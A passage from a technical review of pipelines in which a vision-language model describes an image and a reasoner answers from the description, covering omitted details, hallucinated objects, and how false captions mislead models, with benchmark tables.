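| Gemma 3 27B | Geometry | 32.8 | 28.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Geometry | 30.3 | 28.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Geometry | 30.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
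| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Position of objects | 44.3 | 73.0 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Category of objects | 83.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 |

In geometry, four of the five models scored two to four points lower when working from their own descriptions and considerably higher when working from human ones. This means they could reason well enough from text, but their own descriptions were inadequate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, and its captions may not have been pure descriptions. The prompt called for the governing principles as well as the scene and the values, so a good caption could include the start of a solution. This would help explain why Gemini did better with its own captions than with human ones. The physics figures show a larger gain still, but they appear to contain a mistake. They put Gemini's gain at 44.0% to 55.9%, while the other four models moved by about three points or less. The paper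 presents these figures as averages over three benchmarks, but the open models' scores from the image match the appendix's scores for only one of them, PhysReason. Gemini's score from the image on that benchmark is 33.2%, not 44.0%.

The large gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the best evidence that the split can help without a stronger reasoner. Weng and colleagues report comparable improvements for GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that the models detect where objects are but fail to use this information when they reason from the image. It helped that the questions were only about objects' categories and locations, because the researchers had asked for captions stating both.

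Weng and colleagues also tried keeping the images alongside the captions. The gain on positions shrank from 28.7 points to 10.2, and accuracy on categories fell 6.2 points below the baseline. These results favour answering from the description alone, whereas tests of VDGD on LLaVA-1.5 and similar models favoured keeping the image. The results probably differ because of the descriptions. The image may distract the model when the caption contains everything needed to answer the question, but when the caption is incomplete, the image is the only source of the missing details.

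Ordinary descriptions miss things. GPT-5 correctly answered close to 98% of the questions in *CaptionQA* (2025) from the images and did roughly 9% worse from its own captions. In *MindCube* (2025), which asks about the layout of a scene shown from several viewpoints, replacing the images with brief captions lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy by 12.91%. Longer captions that focused on spatial relations helped only a little.

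A model that reasons from its own description usually does about as well as it does from the image, or slightly worse. The clear exceptions are cases where the captions cover exactly what the questions ask about or may contain part of the solution. Large gains are more typical when the reasoner is stronger than the describer, as with the small models in Prism. Gou and colleagues likewise got better results from a separate text-only reasoner than from having Qwen2.5-VL-7B both describe and reason, even though Qwen could also see the image. These are gains in reasoning, however, and aren't evidence that the answers contain fewer invented details.

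### How many details the strict form invents

Very few experiments measure hallucinated details in description-only answering. Qiao and colleagues tried to estimate them indirectly, by giving each description to the four reasoners in the second Prism table. If at least three chose the same option, that counted as agreement, and the error rate was

error rate = questions with agreement on a wrong answer ÷ questions with agreement

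The idea is that when several different reasoners arrive at the same wrong answer, the description is probably at fault. Such agreement occurred at a rate of 29.9% for GPT-4o's descriptions, 38.0% for GPT-4V's, 43.4% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B's and 56.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The researchers took this as a sign that stronger VLMs hallucinate less. The ranking is plausible, but the percentages aren't hallucination rates. If a description omits the colour of a jacket, four language models with similar priors may all guess black. They may also share a gap in knowledge. Some agreement is chance, since four reasoners choosing at random among four options would agree this much on about 20% of questions. The method also misses any false detail that doesn't affect the answer.

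Jaiswal and colleagues had GPT-4V compare each caption with a human-written one and pass it only if the description, the scientific explanation and the values were all correct. In geometry, the captions Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote without seeing the question passed 30.0% of the time on one benchmark and 21.3% on the other, and the open models' captions never passed more than 10% of the time. Captions could also fail for omissions or faulty explanations, so these failure rates also overstate how often the models invented details. But Gemini answered 71.4% of the questions correctly from those captions. Most of its correct answers must therefore have come from captions with at least one fault, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the caption was accurate.

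Neither study examined what the reasoner added. To do that, someone would have to take every visual claim in the final answer and compare it with both the description and the image. For the kitchen photo, the possible outcomes are these:

| Claim in the answer | True of the photo | False of the photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Also in the description | The tomato is green, as described. | There is a knife, because the describer invented one. |
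| Not in the description | There is a peeler, by a lucky guess. | There is a knife, because the reasoner invented one. |

A user would want to reduce the cases in the right-hand column, and comparing its two entries would show whether to work on the describer or the reasoner. Uppaal and colleagues used a judge to check reasoning chains sentence by sentence against the image. The same judge could check these answers and provide the counts if it were also given the description.

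## What a description leaves out

The fourth premise, that the description contains everything the question needs, can't hold for every question, because no description mentions everything. How much this matters in practice depends on how often someone asks about a missing detail, such as the peeler partly under the board.

### Why text cannot add to the image

In information theory, the limit on what a description can tell about an image is called the data-processing inequality. Let Y be any fact about the scene, such as whether there is a peeler. With d for the description, I for the image and MI for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another,

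MI(Y; d) ≤ MI(Y; I)

The two sides are equal only if the description keeps all the information in the image about Y. The describer can add general knowledge, such as the fact that peelers are sharp, but that isn't evidence about this kitchen.

The inequality sets a limit for an ideal reader, and real VLMs fall well short of one because they don't use everything their image encoders supply. That is why, in the test by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could locate objects much better from its own captions than from the images. The limit is also set by the information in the image, which may be more than the reasoner's encoder captures. If that encoder shrinks every photo to 224 by 224 pixels, a describer with a higher-resolution encoder can pass on small lettering that the reasoner could not have read from the photo.

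### An error budget

A hypothetical example shows how omissions and false statements add up. Suppose a description is sufficient for 80% of questions, omits the needed detail for 12% and states it falsely for 8%. The reasoner answers 90% of questions correctly when the description is sufficient, 25% when the detail is missing and it must guess among four options, and only 5% when the detail is false.

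| Description | Share of questions (%) | Reasoner right (%) | Contribution to accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | 80 | 90 | 72.0 |
| Silent | 12 | 25 | 3.0 |
| False | 8 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 75.4 |

Accuracy drops to 68.9% if ten points move from "sufficient" to "silent", and to 66.9% if they move to "false" instead. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes the two faults, although a false description gives the user a made-up detail that looks like evidence.

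End-to-end answering is more accurate here if it gets more than 75.4% of questions right. Assuming the ratio of omissions to errors in the descriptions stays the same, the pipeline would need sufficient descriptions for about 86% of questions to match an end-to-end model that scores 80%, and for about 73% to match one that scores 70%. Better descriptions alone could not match a model that scores above 90%, because this reasoner gets one question in ten wrong even with a sufficient description.

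If the reasoner declined to answer whenever the description omitted the necessary detail, accuracy would fall by three points, to 72.4%, because the reasoner would no longer make lucky guesses. But it would also stop making things up for 12% of the questions, which is worth the lost accuracy for anyone who wants fewer invented details.

### Fifty questions about every picture

Most benchmarks have one or two questions about each image, so they reveal little about what a description omits. *CaptionQA*, from November 2025, has about 50 per image, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions on 657 images in four domains: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. The researchers listed 69 kinds of information someone might need from such images, such as what an object is made of or whether a table has headers, and had three OpenAI models write questions about each kind.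 They then had Qwen2.5-72B, a language model without vision, answer every question ten times with the options shuffled, and threw out the questions it answered noticeably better than chance.

In the test, a VLM describes the image without seeing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B answers them from the caption alone. Except on yes/no questions, it can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of options other than refusal. With four such options, a refusal scores 0.30, slightly more than a random guess would score on average. Without a caption, Qwen2.5-72B declined up to 92.61% of the time, so it seems to guess fairly little when it can decline.

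The table shows how many points each VLM's score dropped when captions replaced the images. The scores are for answers and don't measure how many details the VLMs invented.

| VLM | Everyday photos | Documents | Shopping pages | Robot scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
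| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

A model that answers well from images doesn't necessarily describe them well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen2.5-72B answered from their captions.

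The gaps probably overstate what the captions omit. Each VLM answers the questions from the image, but Qwen2.5-72B answers them from the caption, so any mistakes it makes lower the caption scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped select the questions. A question skipped human review only if both models chose the official answer when given the image. This favours those two models in the image condition and so widens their gaps.

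Even so, the losses are much larger than Yang and colleagues found when models answered ordinary benchmarks from their own descriptions. Questions in ordinary benchmarks tend to be about something prominent, which most descriptions mention, and some can be guessed from the text. A set of fifty questions about one picture also covers details that people wouldn't think to mention.

### Which details go missing

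The next table gives scores from captions, averaged across all the VLMs, for some of the 25 broad question categories. The prompt was "Describe this image in detail."

| Kind of question | Average score (%) | "Cannot answer" (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relations, everyday photos | 62.8 | 30.6 |
| Layout, documents | 64.7 | 23.7 |
| Objects and their properties, robot scenes | 65.3 | 36.7 |
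| Attributes, everyday photos | 69.0 | 32.5 |
| Whether an object exists, everyday photos | 77.7 | 4.3 |
| Setting, weather and light, everyday photos | 82.3 | 14.7 |
| Setting and use of a product, shopping pages | 86.5 | 6.1 |

The captions conveyed the type of scene best and the positions of objects worst. No model's caption let Qwen2.5-72B correctly answer whether the canopy above a scooter was open or closed. Only 10% of the models' captions led to the right answer about whether some boxes were under or on top of the papers on a shelf, which matters if a robot has to pick up the papers.

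The average score was 85.3% on questions about likely hallucinations, including objects that one might expect but that aren't there. *CaptionQA* takes this as a sign that the models avoid false claims, but it is weak evidence. If an image has no knife and the caption doesn't mention one, the reader can correctly answer "no" to "Is there a knife?" whether or not the describer checked for one.

Longer captions improve accuracy up to a point. Going from captions of about 20 words to 300 words or more raised accuracy by 33.8 points on average. Asking for "very long" captions made them about 50% longer but added only 0.35 points. Longer captions also replaced some refusals with wrong answers. For spatial questions about everyday photos, refusals fell by 43.9 points between the shortest and longest captions, but accuracy rose by only 35.3 points. Some of those new errors may come from false statements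 in the longer captions, and others from Qwen2.5-72B drawing unsupported conclusions from true ones.

### Several views, and the memory of a robot

Captions lose more when the answer depends on combining several pictures. For example, performance drops with brief captions on MindCube, a benchmark that Wang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (2025).

In *CoSpace*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach on views in different directions from a single spot. In one experiment, they gave models one image at a time and used captions to carry information between the views. All four models that they tested with and without this method counted less well with it. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 37.75% to 16.00%, and InternVL2-8B from 38.50% to 27.00%.

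Counting suffers because neighbouring views overlap. If one caption mentions a red car at the right and the next mentions a red car at the left, a reader has to know whether it is the same car. A dent or a shadow visible in the pictures might show this, but there is no reason to mention either when describing one picture alone. Questions about direction were less affected, and two of the four models improved. InternVL2-8B rose from 29.00% to 36.40% at recognising which way an object lay, perhaps because a list such as "north: a car, east: a shop" makes the answer easy to find. The gains don't mean much, because many of these scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give.

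A robot's memory is a harder case, because the robot writes its descriptions long before anyone asks a question. *RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a memory made of captions with one made of images. In the image version, the system stores each video frame with the robot's position, the time and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the frame. To answer a question, a VLM searches the embeddings and looks at the frames it finds. In the caption version, the VLM can search and read only text. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly with each memory. A correct answer often required finding the right place.

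| Test | Image memory | Caption memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos filmed by people, 54 simple questions | 98.1 | 87.0 |
| Videos filmed by people, 41 hard questions | 92.7 | 68.3 |
| Robot in simulated homes, 157 questions | 86.6 | 61.4 |
| Robot in real buildings, 21 questions | 90.0 | 80.5 |
| NaVQA, an existing outdoor benchmark | 75.2 | 74.3 |

Some questions need only what a caption would normally include, as the near tie on NaVQA illustrates. When its questions about medium-length videos asked for a description rather than a place or time, the caption memory was clearly better, with 73.7% against 52.6%. The larger gaps elsewhere may be partly because the captions came from GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than Gemini 3 Pro. A stronger model would probably have lost less.

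Hu and colleagues also give examples of individual failures. In one, someone asks for chicken thighs, but the caption mentions only a refrigerated section with packaged food and prices. In another, someone asks for a smart-home controller, and the model answers wrongly because no caption names one. After three failed searches, it settles on a "black device that could be a computer", while admitting that it has seen nothing described as a controller.

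A third failure came from a caption that added a guess to its observations. It described the outside of a house and noted a stone chimney, "suggesting the presence of a fireplace inside". When someone later asked for a fireplace, the model chose that picture. A reader without the picture could not check the guess.

Adding generic captions can even do harm when nothing else changes. Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *TSG Suggester*, built a search tool that finds the right troubleshooting guide when a cloud service fails. Searching the guides' text alone put the right guide among the top five for 81.20% of 314 incidents. Adding captions of the guides' screenshots to the text lowered this to 58.56%. A caption that describes a picture only as a monitoring dashboard fits a large share of the guides, so it makes them harder to tell apart. This experiment tested search, not question answering,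 but as in the chicken-thigh case, the captions left out the detail that distinguishes one picture from the others.

### Showing the describer the question

The obvious remedy is to give the describer the question. If the question were about the toddler, the describer would be more likely to include what is under the board. The hints that Prism's reasoner writes for its describer serve the same purpose.

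*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) uses 1,422 questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, 610 of them with images. GPT-4o described every image twice, once without the question and once with the question and its answer options. Language models then answered the questions from these captions. The table shows their accuracy on the questions with images, in per cent.

| Reasoner | No caption | Question-blind caption | Question-aware caption |
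| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.8 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| Falcon-3B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 42.2 |

Question-aware captions were about half as long and did about as well, with scores differing by at most three points for each of the 18 models. Eight of the nine smallest models did better with them, while results for the larger models were mixed. Small models may find it harder to pick out the relevant part of a long description. But GPT-4o saw the answer options when it wrote these shorter captions, so it may also have hinted at the solution, which would help weak reasoners most.

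The comparison probably understates the value of knowing the question. Exam questions are usually about the main content of a figure, which a caption written without the question is likely to cover. Models can also answer many of them without the picture, as the scores with no caption show. *BLUEX Revisited* doesn't include scores for models given the images themselves, so it can't show how much both kinds of caption left out. A question about whether a canopy is open or closed would be a better test, because a describer would rarely mention that unless asked.

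### When the question is wrong

Giving the describer the question can also introduce errors. Suppose someone asks about the kitchen photo, "What colour is the knife?" The question presupposes a knife, but the photo has none. A describer that has seen the question may accept the premise and write, "The knife has a black handle." A reasoner that receives only the description would then have nothing in its input to contradict this.

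A describer that isn't given the question can't adopt the question's mistake. Its description would mention the board and the tomato. The reasoner is given the question and may still answer "black", but both it and the user could notice that the description doesn't mention a knife.

Exam questions seldom ask about things that aren't in the figure, so the close results in *BLUEX Revisited* don't measure this risk. DO-Bench is more relevant. Its confident false statements misled LLaVA-1.5-7B far more than they did recent closed models, so an old describer would probably often accept that there is a knife, while a recent one usually wouldn't. But the models in DO-Bench were answering questions, not writing descriptions, and the false statements were explicit. A model may more easily miss an assumption implied by a question about the knife's colour, because nobody has asked it whether the knife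 exists.

One precaution is to ask about the assumption explicitly, by giving the describer the question "Is there a knife? If so, what colour is it?" Another is to have it describe the image twice, first without seeing the question and then after seeing it. A knife that appears only in the second description should be checked, although it could be real, because descriptions written without the question leave out many small objects.

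### Tables, scene graphs and maps

A fixed format can prompt the describer for details that free text tends to omit, but it excludes other details. Hu and colleagues give the example of robot maps with a fixed list of labels, which can't be used to answer a question about a blue hat with a pink bow if the list has no such label.

A data table like DePlot's suits questions about the values in a chart, but it drops the colours, the position of the legend and usually the type of chart. A question such as "What does the dark line show?" cannot be answered from the numbers alone. A table also represents a smooth curve with a limited number of points, so a short peak between two of them disappears. If the bars have no printed values, the describer must estimate them, and an estimated 47 may look the same in the table as a 47 read from a printed label.

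Scene graphs record relations, which free captions often omit, but any graph of a busy scene will leave most of them out because the number of possible relations grows quickly. A scene with n objects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for a kitchen with 20 objects. If the graph has no link between the peeler and the board, a reader can't tell whether the two don't touch or the describer didn't record that they do. Graphs are also poorly suited to matters of degree, such as a cup standing almost at the edge of a table.

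Even a looser structure can lose information. In one condition of *CaptionQA*, the prompt listed the kinds of information to cover but still let the model write free text. Compared with simply asking for a very long caption, this lowered accuracy in 23 of the 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average, although it produced the longest captions of all. The models often named each topic and said little about it. The researchers suggest that the list also pushed models to fabricate details, but they didn't measure this. Their figures point more towards omission, because refusals rose by 8.8 points, and a made-up detail would normally give the model answering from the caption something to use.

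Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, 1,050 MindCube questions with either the photos or a correct map in their place. The map lists each object's position, the direction it faces where relevant, and the positions of the cameras. When the model had to answer at once, it got 37.81% right from the photos and 32.00% from the map, which is about what guessing would achieve. When it could reason first, it got 40.48% right from the photos and 41.43% from the map, so replacing the photos with a correct description made almost no difference to its accuracy.

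The researchers also had the model draw its own map from the photos and then reason with the photos still in view. They counted a map as correct only if the relation between every pair of objects was correct. This tests the description itself, since a wrong relation is a hallucinated detail. Of the simpler maps, which left out the cameras, 7.43% were correct, compared with 0.10% of the fuller maps. Yet answer accuracy was 41.33% with the simpler maps and 40.57% with the fuller ones, no lower than when the model reasoned without drawing a map.

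## False descriptions that the reasoner accepts

The wrong maps in the MindCube experiment may have done no harm because the model still had the photos and made little use of the maps. A false description does more harm when the reasoner relies on it, so the argument needs its third premise, that the description states nothing false about the image.

### How a false phrase reaches the answer

Suppose the describer mistakes the dark edge of the chopping board for a knife. It gives "knife" a probability of 0.55 as the next word and "shadow" 0.40, so under greedy decoding it writes "a knife beside the tomato". It would write the same words if the probability of "knife" were 0.99. The reasoner receives only the text, without the probabilities, so it can't distinguish an uncertain description from a confident one.

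A reasoner that receives only a description can check it only for plausibility. If the description invents a knife on a chopping board, the reasoner will probably accept it, though it might flag an object that rarely appears there. If a language prior caused the error, a reasoner with a similar prior is unlikely to catch it. The reasoner then infers that the knife is within a toddler's reach and should be put away first. These conclusions would be sound if the knife existed, and they make the answer sound more certain than the original guess.

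A reasoner that also has the image could check it for the knife, but its training may not have prepared it to reject a false description. In their survey of hallucination, Liu and colleagues note that most answers in some training sets are "yes", and that models trained on these sets tend to accept misleading prompts and even give explanations for them.

### Planting a false description

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models repeat their own false descriptions when the image stays available. They asked GPT-4V and two open models to describe pictures in detail, then asked about details the models had invented. Of the questions that a model answered correctly when asked separately, more than 59% received an answer that repeated the invention when asked after the description.

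For a larger test, the researchers had ChatGPT write a wrong answer to each of 4,973 questions about photographs, then a detailed description that supported the wrong answer. They put this description into the conversation as if the model being tested had written it, and then asked the question. The flip rate covers only the questions that the model gets right without the description. It is the share of these on which the model gives the planted wrong answer when the description is included. All figures are percentages.

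| Model | Accuracy, question alone | After a true description | After a false description | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 15.0 | 78.2 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 2.6 | 93.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 20.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | – | 52.0 | 23.3 |

The open models followed the text whether it was true or false. The second premise requires a reasoner to follow the description, which is also why a false one is so harmful. An irrelevant earlier exchange lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by only 5.9 points, so a longer conversation can't explain the much larger drop after a false description. The models accepted imagined objects almost every time and false relations less often. GPT-4V sometimes corrected the description in its reply. It also refused about 12% of the questions when asked them alone, which makes its drop look smaller.

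The flip rate measures hallucinated details more directly than accuracy does, because a flipped answer repeats a specific falsehood. But ChatGPT wrote each falsehood to target the question, so the results show what happens when the needed detail is false, not how often that happens. The error budget in the previous section was based on a reasoner getting 5% of such questions right. With the image in view, the open models that Zhong and colleagues tested got between 2.6% and 21.4% right, with most above 5%, and GPT-4V got 52.0%.

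Zhong and colleagues call the effect multimodal hallucination snowballing. As a remedy, they compute each next word twice, with and without the conversation history, and mix the scores:

score = α · score without the history + (1 − α) · score with it

The weight α grows when seeing the image makes a large difference to the model's answer. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description from 15.0% to 32.8%. But another open model, mPLUG-Owl2, became worse at recalling a number from earlier in the conversation, with accuracy falling from 96.8% to 90.9%. Simply telling LLaVA-1.5 to answer from the image lowered its accuracy slightly.

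### Newer models over six turns

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on conversations of six questions. In the third question, the user asks about something that isn't in the picture, such as why a non-existent animal is running. The user then refers to this thing with a word like "it" in the fourth, asks for an inference from it in the fifth, and tells the model to look closely at the image again in the sixth. The table gives accuracy in per cent, as judged by GPT-5.

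| Model | Question 1 | Question 3 | Question 5 | Question 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 56.95 | 9.35 | 69.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 50.95 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 46.70 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 61.25 | 65.15 | 76.35 |

Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected the false premise when it first came up, but rarely answered correctly two questions later, at the fifth question. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 did much better, so a false premise doesn't always lead to later errors. A pipeline's reasoner is like a model at the fifth question because it has to build on a claim already in the text.

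However, these drops don't measure the effect of the falsehood alone, because the questions also differ in difficulty. GPT-5's score had already fallen to 38.95% at the second question, before the main trap. Moreover, the user introduces the falsehood, and a model may be less likely to contradict a user than a description.

Jiang and colleagues take the recovery at the sixth question as evidence that the text had suppressed the visual information without erasing it. That seems right, although an instruction to look again is also a hint that something was wrong. Zhong and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the fifth question only from 3.15% to 3.30%, probably because the question itself assumes the falsehood, so the mistake remains even when the history is removed.

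The same problem occurs in pipelines with many models. In *Visual Multi-Agent System*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) passed text from one model to the next and found that the share of attention on the image fell from 0.165 to 0.063 by the twentieth turn. When they passed a small selection of visual tokens along with the text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on CHAIR, which counts invented objects, improved only from 52.4 to 51.7. The method also requires access to the models' internals.

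### When the text and the picture disagree

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave models an image and a possibly false text in the same prompt. They used 5,500 questions about photos, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most of the questions, GPT-4o wrote one short text that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned the model that the text might contain errors. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the four kinds of question.

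| Model | Photos | Photos with false text | Maths figures | Maths figures with false text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 35.8 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 55.4 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 58.9 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 56.3 | 49.3 |

They also looked at cases where a model gave one answer from the text alone and another from the image alone, and checked which it gave when it had both. Excluding answers that matched neither, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the answer based on the false text 86% of the time on the photo questions, and Claude Sonnet did so 10% of the time. Models tended to follow the text when their confidence was high in the text-only answer and low in the image-only answer. This may be why GPT-4o lost 18 points on mathematical figures and only 8 on photos.

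Even a true description can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added real captions that didn't contain the answer, such as a caption about Greek myths for a question about the colour of a flag in a painting. With these captions, models got wrong between 3.4% (InternVL3-8B) and 13.6% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the questions they had answered correctly from the image alone. Other text of the same length did less harm, so the content of the caption matters. The captions also corrected some wrong answers, which these rates don't count.

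Models don't always prefer text. On a harder set of questions, Zhou and colleagues found that an irrelevant picture distracted most of the seven models more than an irrelevant caption did. The models were generally easier to distract from whichever source they understood less well. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and likewise found that different models favoured different sources. Giving a model both a description and the image is therefore risky, because people add the description mainly to help models that read images poorly, and those models are also the least able to overrule it when it is false.

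The failure may come more from how the model weighs the visual evidence than from how well it sees the image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined models that call a blue banana yellow and found that their internal states still clearly encoded the blue. In that study the image competed with a language prior rather than a written description, but the finding fits the recovery at the sixth question in *MM-Snowball*.

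In *Words or Vision*, instructions to focus on the image had only a small effect. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples worked much better, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text on the photo questions from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with true text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so the model also began to disregard some correct text. Putting the text after the image, which requires no training, also helped one model, Phi-3.5.

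### Why longer descriptions invite inventions

A pipeline needs complete descriptions, and the obvious way to get them is to ask for more detail. This gives the describer more chances to be wrong. Suppose 6% of the objects it names are invented, about the rate that Hsu and colleagues found for the better of the newer open models. If the errors are independent, the chance that a description with n objects contains at least one is

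1 − 0.94ⁿ

If each object in a description has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 27% for five objects and 71% for twenty. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) distinguishes this effect from a rise in the error rate itself as the describer turns to finer details. In captions of 500 images, objects mentioned later were smaller on average, so they were probably harder to make out.

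Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found that invented objects clustered towards the end of captions by three early VLMs. To test whether length was the cause, they cropped each picture to about a third of its area. In another test, they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made the inventions appear earlier. They conclude that a model invents when it has run out of things it recognises but still has to produce a full answer. These results concern where inventions appear, not how many there are, but they suggest that asking for exhaustive detail is riskiest for a bare scene, where the describer has little left to add except guesses once it has mentioned the board and the tomato.

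Early errors also lead to later ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that when the invented objects were removed from a caption's second sentence, the following sentences contained fewer inventions and more real objects. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) distinguishes later inventions that follow from the first one, such as a cutting motion inferred from an invented knife, from independent ones. Correcting the original mistake should remove only the inventions that follow from it.

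At some point the extra detail stops being worth the risk, since the "very long" captions in *CaptionQA* hardly improved the answers.

### Checking each claim

The most direct remedy is to check the description before the reasoner uses it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, proposed a five-stage method that requires no training. For the kitchen photo, it would work roughly like this:

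1. A language model picks out the main objects in the text: board, tomato, knife.
2. It writes questions about them, such as "Is there a knife?" and "What colour is the tomato?"
3. Specialised vision models answer the questions from the image.
4. The system turns the answers into a list of claims, such as "There is no knife."
5. A language model corrects the text to match the list and adds the supporting evidence.

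A later variant, described in the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), starts with several captions, checks them with such tools and has a language model write the final caption from the results. A system can also check objects while the describer is still writing. According to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, using a detector this way reduced hallucinations without making captions less varied, but slowed generation considerably. Huo and colleagues object that checking afterwards is also resource-intensive, and that its quality depends on the extra model.

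An imperfect checker also removes true statements, and this matters more as describers improve. Suppose the checker judges 90% of both true and false claims correctly. If 28 of every 100 claims are false, about the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 invents objects, the checker removes 25 false claims and 7 true ones. If only 6 are false, it removes about 5 false claims and 9 true ones. The description becomes more faithful, but it leaves out more of what the reasoner may need. Flagging doubtful claims for a second check, instead of removing them immediately, would avoid some of that loss.

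The choice of checker also matters. Uppaal and colleagues found that a Claude model was much better at checking ThinkLite-VL's reasoning than ThinkLite-VL itself was. An object detector is less likely to share a VLM's language prior, but it can't judge whether a tomato is ripe or whether someone is about to slice it.

### Keeping what several descriptions agree on

Another approach is to generate several descriptions and keep only the details that recur. This works if errors are random, but many aren't. Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts to generate descriptions of each image. About 70% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in more than one description.

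A filter that keeps only objects mentioned in at least two of the five descriptions may not reduce the number of invented objects. Suppose the descriptions contain 100 invented mentions, an average of 20 each, and 30 of these are of objects that appear only once. The filter removes those 30. The other 70 could leave as few as 14 invented objects in the filtered description, if each appears in all five, or as many as 35, if each appears in two. A single ordinary description would contain 20. The filtered description would also contain more real objects, so the proportion of inventions might still fall. A stricter filter would remove more inventions, along with small real objects such as the peeler that only one description mentions.

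Generating varied descriptions takes more computing and can also increase hallucination. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 produced 17.8 hallucinated tokens per hundred when it chose words at random according to their probabilities, and 16.2 with a method that searches for the most likely text.

Using different models as describers should help, because they don't all misread the same things. But models trained on similar pictures and captions can learn the same associations. If three describers each invent a knife in 10% of kitchen photos, and their errors are independent, at least two will agree on it in 2.8% of photos. If they always make the mistake on the same photos, they will agree in 10%, and a majority vote will be no more accurate than a single describer. The four VLMs that Li and colleagues tested all tended to invent COCO's most common objects, which suggests that real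 describers fall somewhere between these two cases.

Merging descriptions without a vote can make them less accurate. One system for captioning 3D objects had GPT-4 combine captions of several views. *Leveraging VLM-Based Pipelines to Annotate 3D Objects* (2023) found that the combined caption could be 5.6 times as long as the longest original and could name incompatible things, such as "a banana and a chicken". Picking the best-scoring caption instead gave shorter and more accurate text.

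### Marking doubt and declining to answer

If the describer wrote "possibly a knife, or the edge of the board", the reasoner would be less likely to assume that there is a knife. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder warning, a remark that the caption might be wrong, on five open reasoning models. Captions that pointed to a wrong answer lowered the models' accuracy substantially. Adding the remark recovered part of the loss, but the same kind of remark lowered accuracy when the caption was right. A general warning is therefore of little use. The describer has to identify the claims that are most likely to be false and express doubt about those.

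A reasoner could also decline to answer. This is a good response when the description omits something, but a false description gives the reasoner no obvious reason to decline. The description "a knife beside the tomato" seems to contain everything needed to answer the question about the toddler.

The same researchers added an "I'm not sure" option to their questions. Accuracy tended to fall, most sharply when the text was misleading. Replacing a wrong answer with "I'm not sure" leaves accuracy unchanged, so the models must have given up some correct answers. The accuracy scores don't measure how many false statements the option prevented, so they aren't enough to judge whether adding it was worthwhile.

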